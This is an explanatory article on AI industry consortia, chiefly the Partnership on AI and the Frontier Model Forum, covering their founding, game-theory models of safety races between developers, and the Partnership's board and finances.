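# The Partnership on AI and other industry consortia: how competing AI developers work together on risk

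## What AI industry consortia are and how they arose

An AI industry consortium is a standing organisation through which companies, many of them competitors, pursue a shared aim in developing or using artificial intelligence. Some consortia also admit universities, charities and public bodies. The largest AI developers have set up several since 2016, and the same few companies belong to most of them. Google and Microsoft, for instance, helped to found both the broad Partnership on AI in 2016 and the much smaller Frontier Model Forum in 2023.

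A consortium is a standing organisation with members, staff, a budget and continuing meetings. Companies also endorse joint statements without setting up an organisation. For example, on 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented ten principles for AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to develop, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

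### Three forms of consortium

AI consortia come in three forms, which differ in who may join and in what the organisation can make a member do.

A multistakeholder body brings companies together with civil society groups and academics. The main example is the Partnership on AI, whose *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140 funders and partners. They include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Anthropic is not on the list. Such bodies mostly publish recommended practices, which no company has to follow, even if it is a partner. The Partnership on AI's home page offers guidance on releasing large AI models safely, on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered) and on sharing the economic gains from AI with workers.

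The Frontier Model Forum is a developers-only body, open only to companies that build AI. Its *Membership* page listed six in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum writes mostly technical guidance, supports outside research and gives members a private channel for warnings. It probably has the most influence over a company before the company joins. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy the most capable models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute. Once it joins, a company receives advice and takes on whatever obligations it chooses to sign.

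A self-regulatory organisation goes further by making rules for the firms in an industry and enforcing them, with the industry's own money and usually under a government agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which writes rules for the firms that sell securities to the public and sends in examiners. It can fine a firm or expel it, and a broker generally has to be a member to deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA. In the autumn of 2026, a body of this kind for AI was still only a plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes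 Shape*, however, the three companies meant to go ahead without the government oversight that FINRA has.

### The founding of the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's London-based AI unit DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, or Partnership on AI, in New York on 28 September 2016. The idea seems to have come from researchers more than from executives. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, scientists at the founding companies had been talking for about a year, and at some point in 2016 they began discussing a non-profit. Two of the researchers became the Partnership's interim co-chairs: Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

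AI was booming at the time. Deep learning, a method of training large neural networks on examples, had quickly improved translation, image recognition and the speech recognition behind assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In March 2016 a DeepMind program had beaten a champion at the board game Go. Investors had just put more than $1 billion into AI start-ups in a single quarter, a record. On launch day, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, pointed out that the founders were already using AI to compete with one another in consumer electronics and business software. He judged that the new body was at least partly an effort to calm the public. People feared that AI would take their jobs, which Parloff considered rational, and that machines would escape human control, which he considered irrational or at least premature.

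The founders set fairly mild aims in light of those fears. In their press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to improve public understanding of AI, formulate best practices and publish research under an open licence. The subjects ranged from ethics, fairness and privacy to the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. The founders also said that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments, and they offered half the seats on its board to people from outside the member companies. The release did not commit any of the founders to changing or withholding a product.

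They were more ambitious about openness. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, argued that securing the benefits of AI would take public engagement, transparency and ethical debate as well as good algorithms, and he wanted the Partnership to supply new forms of accountability. Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, reported praise from two outsiders, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length on the dangers of advanced AI, and the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. The Partnership had asked for these comments, so they are weak evidence of how the wider field received it.

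ITPro's *Tech giants form ‘ethical AI’ supergroup* noted that OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, and Apple, with which Horvitz was already in discussions, were absent at the launch. Apple's membership became public on 27 January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*). Because Apple was named a founding member despite joining late, the Partnership's publications sometimes refer to five founding companies and sometimes to six.

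The same announcement filled the outside seats on the board. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* listed six new trustees, including a director of the American Civil Liberties Union, an economist, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Six years later, as chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei helped launch the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the group of technology companies became a multistakeholder organisation when these trustees joined.

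The Partnership on AI's agenda widened as its membership grew. *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline for its tenth anniversary, records a first meeting of all partners in Berlin in 2017 and four working groups in 2018. One group worked on AI in settings where failure could be dangerous. The other three covered fairness and accountability, labour and the economy, and AI's wider effects on society.

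### The founding of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The week before, leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments (public promises that no law or contract enforces) at a White House meeting. McKay, in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum*, described the forum as coming soon after that meeting.

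The Forum focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the launch statement published by Anthropic (2023), the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, a definition that, read literally, no existing model can meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* later gave a workable definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

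Suppose models were judged on a single benchmark, and the best model in wide use for a year or more scored 60. Under the Forum's definition, a company whose new model scored 65 would have a frontier model, even if a rival had just released one that scored 80, but a company whose best model scored 58 would not. The threshold rises as newer models pass the 12-month mark, so a developer that stopped improving its models would eventually fall below it. The Forum chose a definition wider than "the best model today" to bring in more of the companies that could contribute.

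Two of the four developers that formed the second body had helped to found the Partnership. The four made no complaint about the Partnership, and their launch statement praised it and offered to work with it. Their reasons for wanting another body therefore have to be inferred from their plans, much of which would have fitted badly into an organisation whose partners included broadcasters, campaign groups and United Nations agencies.

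They wanted to develop evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it fails, and to build a public library of them. The companies that train the models have much of the expertise for this and control access to the models. They also wanted secure ways to exchange information about risks, modelled on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling anyone else. Some findings may never be fit for publication. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a scheme that divides the results of biological safety tests into those for the general public, those for trusted experts and those that a company should keep private. Speed was another reason, since a few similar companies can presumably agree on a text sooner than a hundred dissimilar organisations. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called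 the work urgent and thought the Forum was well placed to act quickly.

Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Frontier Model Forum less flatteringly, as a trade organisation whose purpose was to help craft regulation, and perhaps as the first true AI lobby. The Forum states that it does not lobby. That may well be accurate, but Confino may still have a point. The founders listed work with policymakers among their objectives, and companies can influence regulators without lobbying if they write the standard account of good practice that regulators read.

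The Forum has narrowed its focus further since 2023. Its founders had also promised to support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, but that aim is not among the three mandates the Forum now lists: best practice, safety science and information-sharing. It concentrates on threats to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. Its members also treat "model autonomy" as a capability of concern, which revives, in more technical terms, the fear that Parloff had set aside as premature in 2016.

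The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Its founding companies and several philanthropists also backed a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. One of the fund's grants went to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test uses 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, to measure how well a model can help someone work out why a laboratory procedure with a virus has gone wrong. Developers can use the result to judge whether their model would give practical help to someone trying to do dangerous work.

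### Other bodies

Several other consortia share members with these two, though not all of them have much to do with risk. MLCommons, founded in 2020, is mainly a technical body. Chip makers, cloud companies and universities use it to maintain MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. It has more recently added a benchmark for how chatbots handle hazardous requests.

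The Coalition for Secure AI deals only with security risks. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others started it in 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation, to develop guidance and tools that protect AI systems against theft, tampering and attack.

The AI Alliance promotes open-source AI, meaning models and software that anyone may download and adapt. IBM and Meta launched it with some fifty other organisations in December 2023. Some participants work on safety, but the Alliance's main aim is to promote the open-source approach to building and distributing AI. IBM and Meta, which led the Alliance, both had a commercial interest in that approach.

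The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity is more specialised. It maintains a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from and who has edited it. The Partnership on AI traces the coalition to conversations among its own partners at a 2019 meeting.

### Flagging risks and agreeing practices

The consortia that deal with risk do two different jobs for their members. One is flagging risks, which means telling others about a danger that somebody has found. For example, engineers at one company might discover a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model past its safeguards, and suspect that it would also work on competitors' models. The Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 that gives them a channel for warning each other. Such warnings are specific and often urgent, and a single company can act on one even if the others do nothing.

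Agreeing on practices is slower. The companies try to settle in advance what a careful developer should do, which helps only to the extent that they then put money or time into doing it. In May 2025, for example, the Forum published a brief on biosafety thresholds. It describes an emerging consensus among developers about the level of biological capability at which a model may need further testing or stronger safeguards, and gives initial advice on how to tell from the evidence that a model has reached that level. Each company still decides whether to run the tests and act on the results.

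## Why competitors would cooperate on safety, and when cooperation holds

A safety test costs a developer money, and acting on a bad result can delay a release by months. If rivals release their models in the meantime, the careful company may lose customers and gain little in return. It is therefore not obvious why competitors would agree on careful practices, or why they would keep to such an agreement.

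In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield tried to work out when competing AI developers would cooperate on safety. All three had posts at OpenAI, so they were writing about a problem their own employer faced. By responsible development they mean testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system that does badly. They argue that companies may fail to work this way even if they would all prefer to, because each expects the others to cut corners.

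### Why safety may pay too little

Companies in most industries have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers pay more for them, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators can fine a careless firm. Askell and colleagues think all three incentives work less well for AI.

Customers have trouble telling a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor test when a failure might be irreversible. The developer may not know whether a system is safe either, since neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input.

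Liability law works poorly when the harm falls on outsiders. If a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the tool harms the defendants, who aren't the developer's customers. If AI makes people distrust what they read online, no single company is clearly to blame. A disaster might cost more than a company and its insurer could pay, and a company has no financial reason to limit the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt it either way.

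Regulation could fill these gaps, but in 2019 little of it dealt specifically with AI. Askell and colleagues also doubted that regulators would understand the technology well enough, or that one country's rules would bind companies that could move to another. In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described approval processes as minimal or non-existent for most AI applications. It contrasts AI developers with drug makers, who also hurry to reach the market but rarely compete by skimping on safety. Drug makers must test a drug extensively before selling it, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Competition therefore does not have to reduce safety, provided that something, such as regulation or customer demand, penalizes carelessness.

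Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit in order to analyze a worst case, though they do not believe this is true. They warn that talking about companies this way can help make it true.

### What a race adds

A company that spends less on safety can usually spend more on speed. Being early may bring patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. If one company cuts its safety work to get ahead, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs to catch up. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner.

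This is a collective action problem because all the companies would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers prices for customers, but a race to the bottom on safety harms both the public and the companies. In this argument, cooperating means only maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

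Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

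Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team can expect s(1 − e). Holding back is at least as good when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

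With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that to 40%. Disaster is more likely in this model when competitors are close, because a leader with a close rival cannot spare the time for precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity is at its maximum, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the safety level is one half with two teams and one fifth with five.

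The model is crude, with one decision and one winner, but some evidence suggests that people under pressure behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. The data did not support a preregistered comparison between levels of risk. That is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes companies will slow down simply because the danger has grown, though participants in an experiment are very different from a company's board.

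### When cooperating pays

Askell and colleagues simplify the problem to two companies. Each company either cooperates by keeping up its safety work or defects by letting it slip. The letters below are one company's payoffs.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

So a is what the company gets when both are careful, and b is what it gets when it alone is careful. If it cuts corners while its rival is careful, it gets c, and if both cut corners, it gets d. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimation, that its rival will cooperate. The company does better on average by cooperating when

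p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is the average payoff from cooperating, and the right side is the average payoff from defecting. Rearranged, the condition is p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The company weighs what it gains by matching a careful rival against what it loses by being careful alone.

Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how the condition works.

| Situation | a | b | c | d | The company cooperates |
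|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | never |
| Penalty for exploiting a careful rival | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | if p is above 2/3 |
| The same penalty, plus help for a company that is careful alone | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | if p is above 1/2 |
| Penalty that applies even when both defect | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 | always |

Without a consortium, a company whose rival cooperates with probability p gets 6p on average by cooperating and 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2, by defecting. Defecting is better by 2 whatever the value of p, so both companies defect and get 2 each, although they could have had 6 each by cooperating. More trust would not help, because even a company certain that its rival will cooperate gets 8 by defecting and 6 by cooperating.

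A penalty of 3 for defecting while the rival cooperates lowers c to 5. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, defecting is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, and cooperating is worth 6p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 2/3. If the consortium also helps a developer that cooperates alone, raising b to 1, cooperating is worth 5p + 1 and is better when p is above 1/2.

The last row depends on who imposes the penalty. If one member of a two-company club stops cooperating, the other can perhaps punish it, but if both stop, no member is left to impose the penalty. An outside body could still fine both. In this example, the same penalty of 3 would then be enough to make each company cooperate even if it expected the other not to.

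Outsiders can't easily tell which row real companies are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men meant what they said, they prefer a to c, and the obstacle is a low p. But a company that secretly preferred c would also have reason to say the same thing, because it would gain the most if its rivals slowed down.

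### The five factors and what a consortium can supply

Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more attractive, one from each quantity in the condition: high trust (a higher p), shared upside (a higher a), low exposure (a higher b), low advantage (a lower c) and shared downside (a lower d). They suggest encouraging cooperation by correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals and risks, doing research together, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding or punishing companies according to their safety standards. A consortium could help with all of these, but some require it to know what its members are actually doing.

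| Factor | What a consortium could supply | Possible without monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Regular meetings; disclosure of safety plans and test results | In part: members can state their intentions, but rivals have to take them on faith |
| Shared upside | Joint safety research; common tests and datasets | Yes |
| Low exposure | Tools that make precautions cheaper for a company that takes them alone | Yes |
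| Low advantage | Fines, expulsion or public criticism for a member that cuts corners | No |
| Shared downside | Evidence of what would happen if everyone cut corners; penalties that apply even then | Evidence yes, penalties no |

Shared research is the easiest of these to organise, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends it as one way out of the race. But it does less for cooperation if careless members benefit as much as careful ones. Adding 1 to all four payoffs in the table, for example, leaves the condition for cooperation unchanged. To make cooperation more likely, the research has to be worth more to companies that take precautions. A cheaper safety test would qualify, because a company that skips the test saves nothing.

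A promise can also lower exposure. OpenAI had pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. A rival that believed this would risk less by taking its time. The pledge covered only projects whose values OpenAI approved of, which left OpenAI a good deal of discretion over which projects qualified.

Low advantage is the factor that matters most when c is larger than a, and it is the one a consortium cannot provide without checking what its members do. If it relied on members' own reports, it would mostly punish the honest ones. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear industry's safety programme, which has a government regulator behind it, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists,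 proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. An insurer that had to pay for a member's accident would at least have a reason to inspect that member beforehand.

A shared downside may not be enough to stop firms from racing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each would expect to lose by reaching the goal. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the payoff table, a catastrophe that spares nobody lowers both b and d. The condition depends on the difference between them, so even a very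 low d may change little. The model also offers one reason why executives might call for regulation while spending billions on the race, which is that a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

### Testing the assumptions

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that it may not. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this is often the better position. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines both cases. Where being first is an advantage, companies release their systems too early, and the problem worsens as their technologies become more alike. Where it is not, companies may wait and let rivals experiment, so that too few enter the market. A consortium that urged these companies to be more cautious would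 be addressing the wrong problem.

The argument also treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, although in practice companies can be more or less careful, and may neglect safety without meaning to. It therefore misses that a company can get around an agreement by keeping the promised safety standard and speeding up elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models three laboratories that each devote 5% of their computing power to safety and 50% to making their models more capable. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan borrows from another group's scenario and does not offer as a forecast. If a rule raises every laboratory's safety share to 25%, each raises its capability share to 75% in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. A shared limit on capability research lowers it to 6%, even with safety still at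 5%.

Gan's model probably exaggerates the size of that response. The laboratories in it earn nothing from serving customers, so they stop entirely to go faster, which no real company could afford for long. But the point matters for consortia, whose guidance mostly covers tests and safeguards and seldom pace. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

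A voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold in this model either. Each laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, so before delaying another month, it demands about 33 times as large a reduction in danger as the three would if they decided together. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits itself to caution can lead its rivals to slow down as well. But Gan finds that rivals' reactions depend on the size of the prize, and that when one laboratory slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the others follow only part of the way.

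### Repeated dealings and early detection

Companies in a consortium meet repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier. If a company cuts corners or takes care this year, its rivals may do the same next year. Askell and colleagues therefore expect their table, which covers only a single round, to err on the side of pessimism. Over many rounds, what matters is how likely a rival is to cooperate if the company cooperates and to defect if it defects. Some forgiveness also helps, because without it a misunderstanding could lead to growing distrust.

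Two companies that would not cooperate in a single round will do so if they are reasonably likely to meet again, as the invented numbers in the first row of the table show. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and never again after that. Defecting brings 8 instead of 6 in the first round, a gain of 2, and then 2 instead of 6 in every later round, a loss of 4 each time. If w is the chance that another round will follow, the company can expect w/(1 − w) later rounds. Cooperating is the better choice when 4w/(1 − w) is greater than 2, which is true whenever w is above one third.

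Very rapid progress removes this help. If the next system might give its owner a lead that nobody could close, w is small and the companies are back in the single-round game. Askell and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but it may be the most serious difficulty for consortia, because retaliation would stop deterring companies just when the systems became most dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a more exact account of when restraint between two firms can last. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (flat out). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, somewhere between the two. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. One's own progress raises profits at rate α and the rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends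 on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single disaster rate:

- If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent restraint cannot last.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both sustain themselves.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and universal racing cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both showed restraint, but neither can bring about mutual restraint alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down for a while against a rival that always races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Mutual restraint and racing are both stable between the two limits, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. A consortium's meetings and disclosures could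 presumably do the most good in this range. Faster progress on safety also helps, because it lowers both limits.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. Askell and colleagues made the same assumption and admitted that it was doubtful, since companies may not agree on what counts as breaking an agreement. In practice, a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals find out, a firm that secretly races builds up a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safe development as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half and the secret lasts six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, restraint generally survives only if the delay is short enough. To shorten it, they suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, such as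 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, with two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable anyone is and 67% if everybody knows. The conclusions differ because the teams in this model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is, whereas firms that can react to one another can use it to catch cheating. Companies that release new models every few months are closer to the second case.

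Even then, better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, that news of it takes time to arrive, and that each firm fears its rival may be the kind that never stops. Quick news makes it safer to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing on until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In their example, each firm thinks the other is only about 8% likely to be sensible. When news is slow, they can still stop together on an agreed date. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 times the average time a race takes to end in disaster, this no longer works and both race on. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 times that average time to disaster.

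## How the Partnership on AI is governed and funded

The Partnership on AI is a charity under American tax law, so each year it has to file a public return, Form 990, listing its income, spending, directors and best-paid staff. Companies supply about half of its money and half of its directors. The Partnership has rules to stop companies from controlling what it publishes, but these rules work better against some kinds of pressure than others.

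### The board

In 2016, the founders planned a board of ten. When Apple joined, the board grew to twelve, with six directors from companies and six from non-profits. Apple's first director was Tom Gruber, who worked on its voice assistant Siri, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind share one seat, which prevents a single corporate group from having two votes. The seat is supposed to rotate between them every year, but the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list a DeepMind director for every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2021, when Greg Corrado of Google was on the board.

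The board has since grown to 18. The table combines the roster in the Partnership on AI's *Our Team* with three replacements the organization announced in August 2025. Some directors may have changed employers since then.

| From companies | From non-profit and public bodies |
|---|---|
| Natasha Crampton, Microsoft | Jatin Aythora, BBC Research & Development |
| Roslyn Docktor, IBM | Esha Bhandari, American Civil Liberties Union |
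| Jerremy Holland, Apple | Christina Colclough, The Why Not Lab |
| Helen King, Google DeepMind | Angela Kane, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation |
| Lama Nachman, Intel | Vukosi Marivate, University of Pretoria |
| Premkumar Natarajan, Capital One | Lori McGlinchey, Ford Foundation |
| Joelle Pineau, Meta | Martin Tisné, AI Collaborative |
| Rohit Prasad, Amazon | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution |
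| Brittany Smith, OpenAI | Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Brown University |

All the founding companies still have a seat, and together they hold a third of the board. If the directors decide by simple majority, a strategy needs at least one vote from the company directors and at least one from the non-profit directors to pass.

The Partnership on AI's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), reports 19 voting board members, probably 18 outside directors and the chief executive. It classes 17 of them as independent. The tax authorities define independence narrowly, mostly by whether a director takes pay from the charity or does business with it, so an employee of one of the Partnership's largest donors can qualify.

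### What the board decides

The directors approve the overall research strategy and each new partner, but they do not decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects. The Partnership on AI adopted this limit so that directors could not dictate results, even when those results would hurt the founding companies' profits.

The limit should make it hard for a company to have an unwelcome finding removed from a report. It does less to stop a company from keeping a subject from being studied at all, because the directors still approve the strategy that projects are based on and set the chief executive's pay.

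The conflict-of-interest policy probably would not help much here. According to the 2024 return, directors and senior staff must disclose any financial interest in a transaction or arrangement that the board is considering. This would cover a director whose firm wanted to sell the Partnership office software, but it is less clear whether it would cover one whose employer sells the kind of AI system that a proposed project might criticise.

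In October 2025 the Partnership added an expert advisory body, the SAIGE Council, which its *Workstream* page presents as a support for its "excellence and independence". The council can warn the Partnership that it is avoiding a topic in its research agenda, but presumably cannot overrule the board.

### Leadership

Terah Lyons was the first executive director, from late 2017 until January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, took over as acting director that year and is now chief executive.

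For most of the Partnership's history, the chair of the board worked for one of the founding companies. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair for about six years, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him in 2023. Early in 2026 the Partnership named Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, as Holland's successor. The new vice-chairs were Nicol Turner Lee, a researcher who founded the AI Equity Lab, and Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One. Natarajan previously represented Amazon on the board. None of the three now works for a frontier developer, although the developers have kept their seats on the board.

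### Income and spending

The founders paid for the Partnership's early years with multi-year grants. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax returns that ProPublica collected.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
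| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

In its first two years the Partnership took in $17.7 million and spent less than $4 million. It then ran deficits for five years in a row, and its net assets fell by more than half. The deficits were probably less serious than they look, because American accounting rules generally require a charity to record a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it. The later deficits may partly reflect planned spending of money the founders had already given. Still, the savings could not have lasted many more years at that rate. In 2024 contributions rose by 43%, to $8.4 million, and the Partnership had its first surplus since 2018. Its net assets at the end of that year would have covered about ten months of spending.

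The Partnership had 28 employees in 2024, and salaries came to about $5.3 million, nearly two-thirds of its spending. Finlay earned $337,293. The Partnership is small compared with the companies it advises, though its revenue was about three times that of the Frontier Model Forum.

The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) puts its funding at 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy. The tax returns do not separate company money from foundation money.

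The returns do show how much the Partnership depends on large donors. To remain a public charity, it has to show that enough of its support comes from a broad base. The test covers five years and counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, which was about $700,000 per donor for 2020 to 2024. The Partnership received $33.3 million in contributions over that period, of which $15.0 million was above the per-donor limit. The large donors gave more than $15.0 million in total, because that figure leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them. If there were ten such donors, they gave about $22 million, or two-thirds of the contributions. The Partnership passed the test, with 52% of its support counted as public against a requirement of one-third.

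Foundations have been among the Partnership on AI's funders for years. An earlier version of its funding page named Ford, Knight, Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures and Sloan. The MacArthur Foundation gave $800,000 in 2020 to cover two and a half years of general costs. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years.

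Some of these foundations have also held seats in the non-profit half of the board. Eric Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair from 2017 to 2023, and Lori McGlinchey of Ford is a director now. Foundations don't sell AI products, so they have no obvious commercial reason to soften a finding. But some of the non-profit directors do come from organizations that fund the Partnership.

### What unearmarked money protects against

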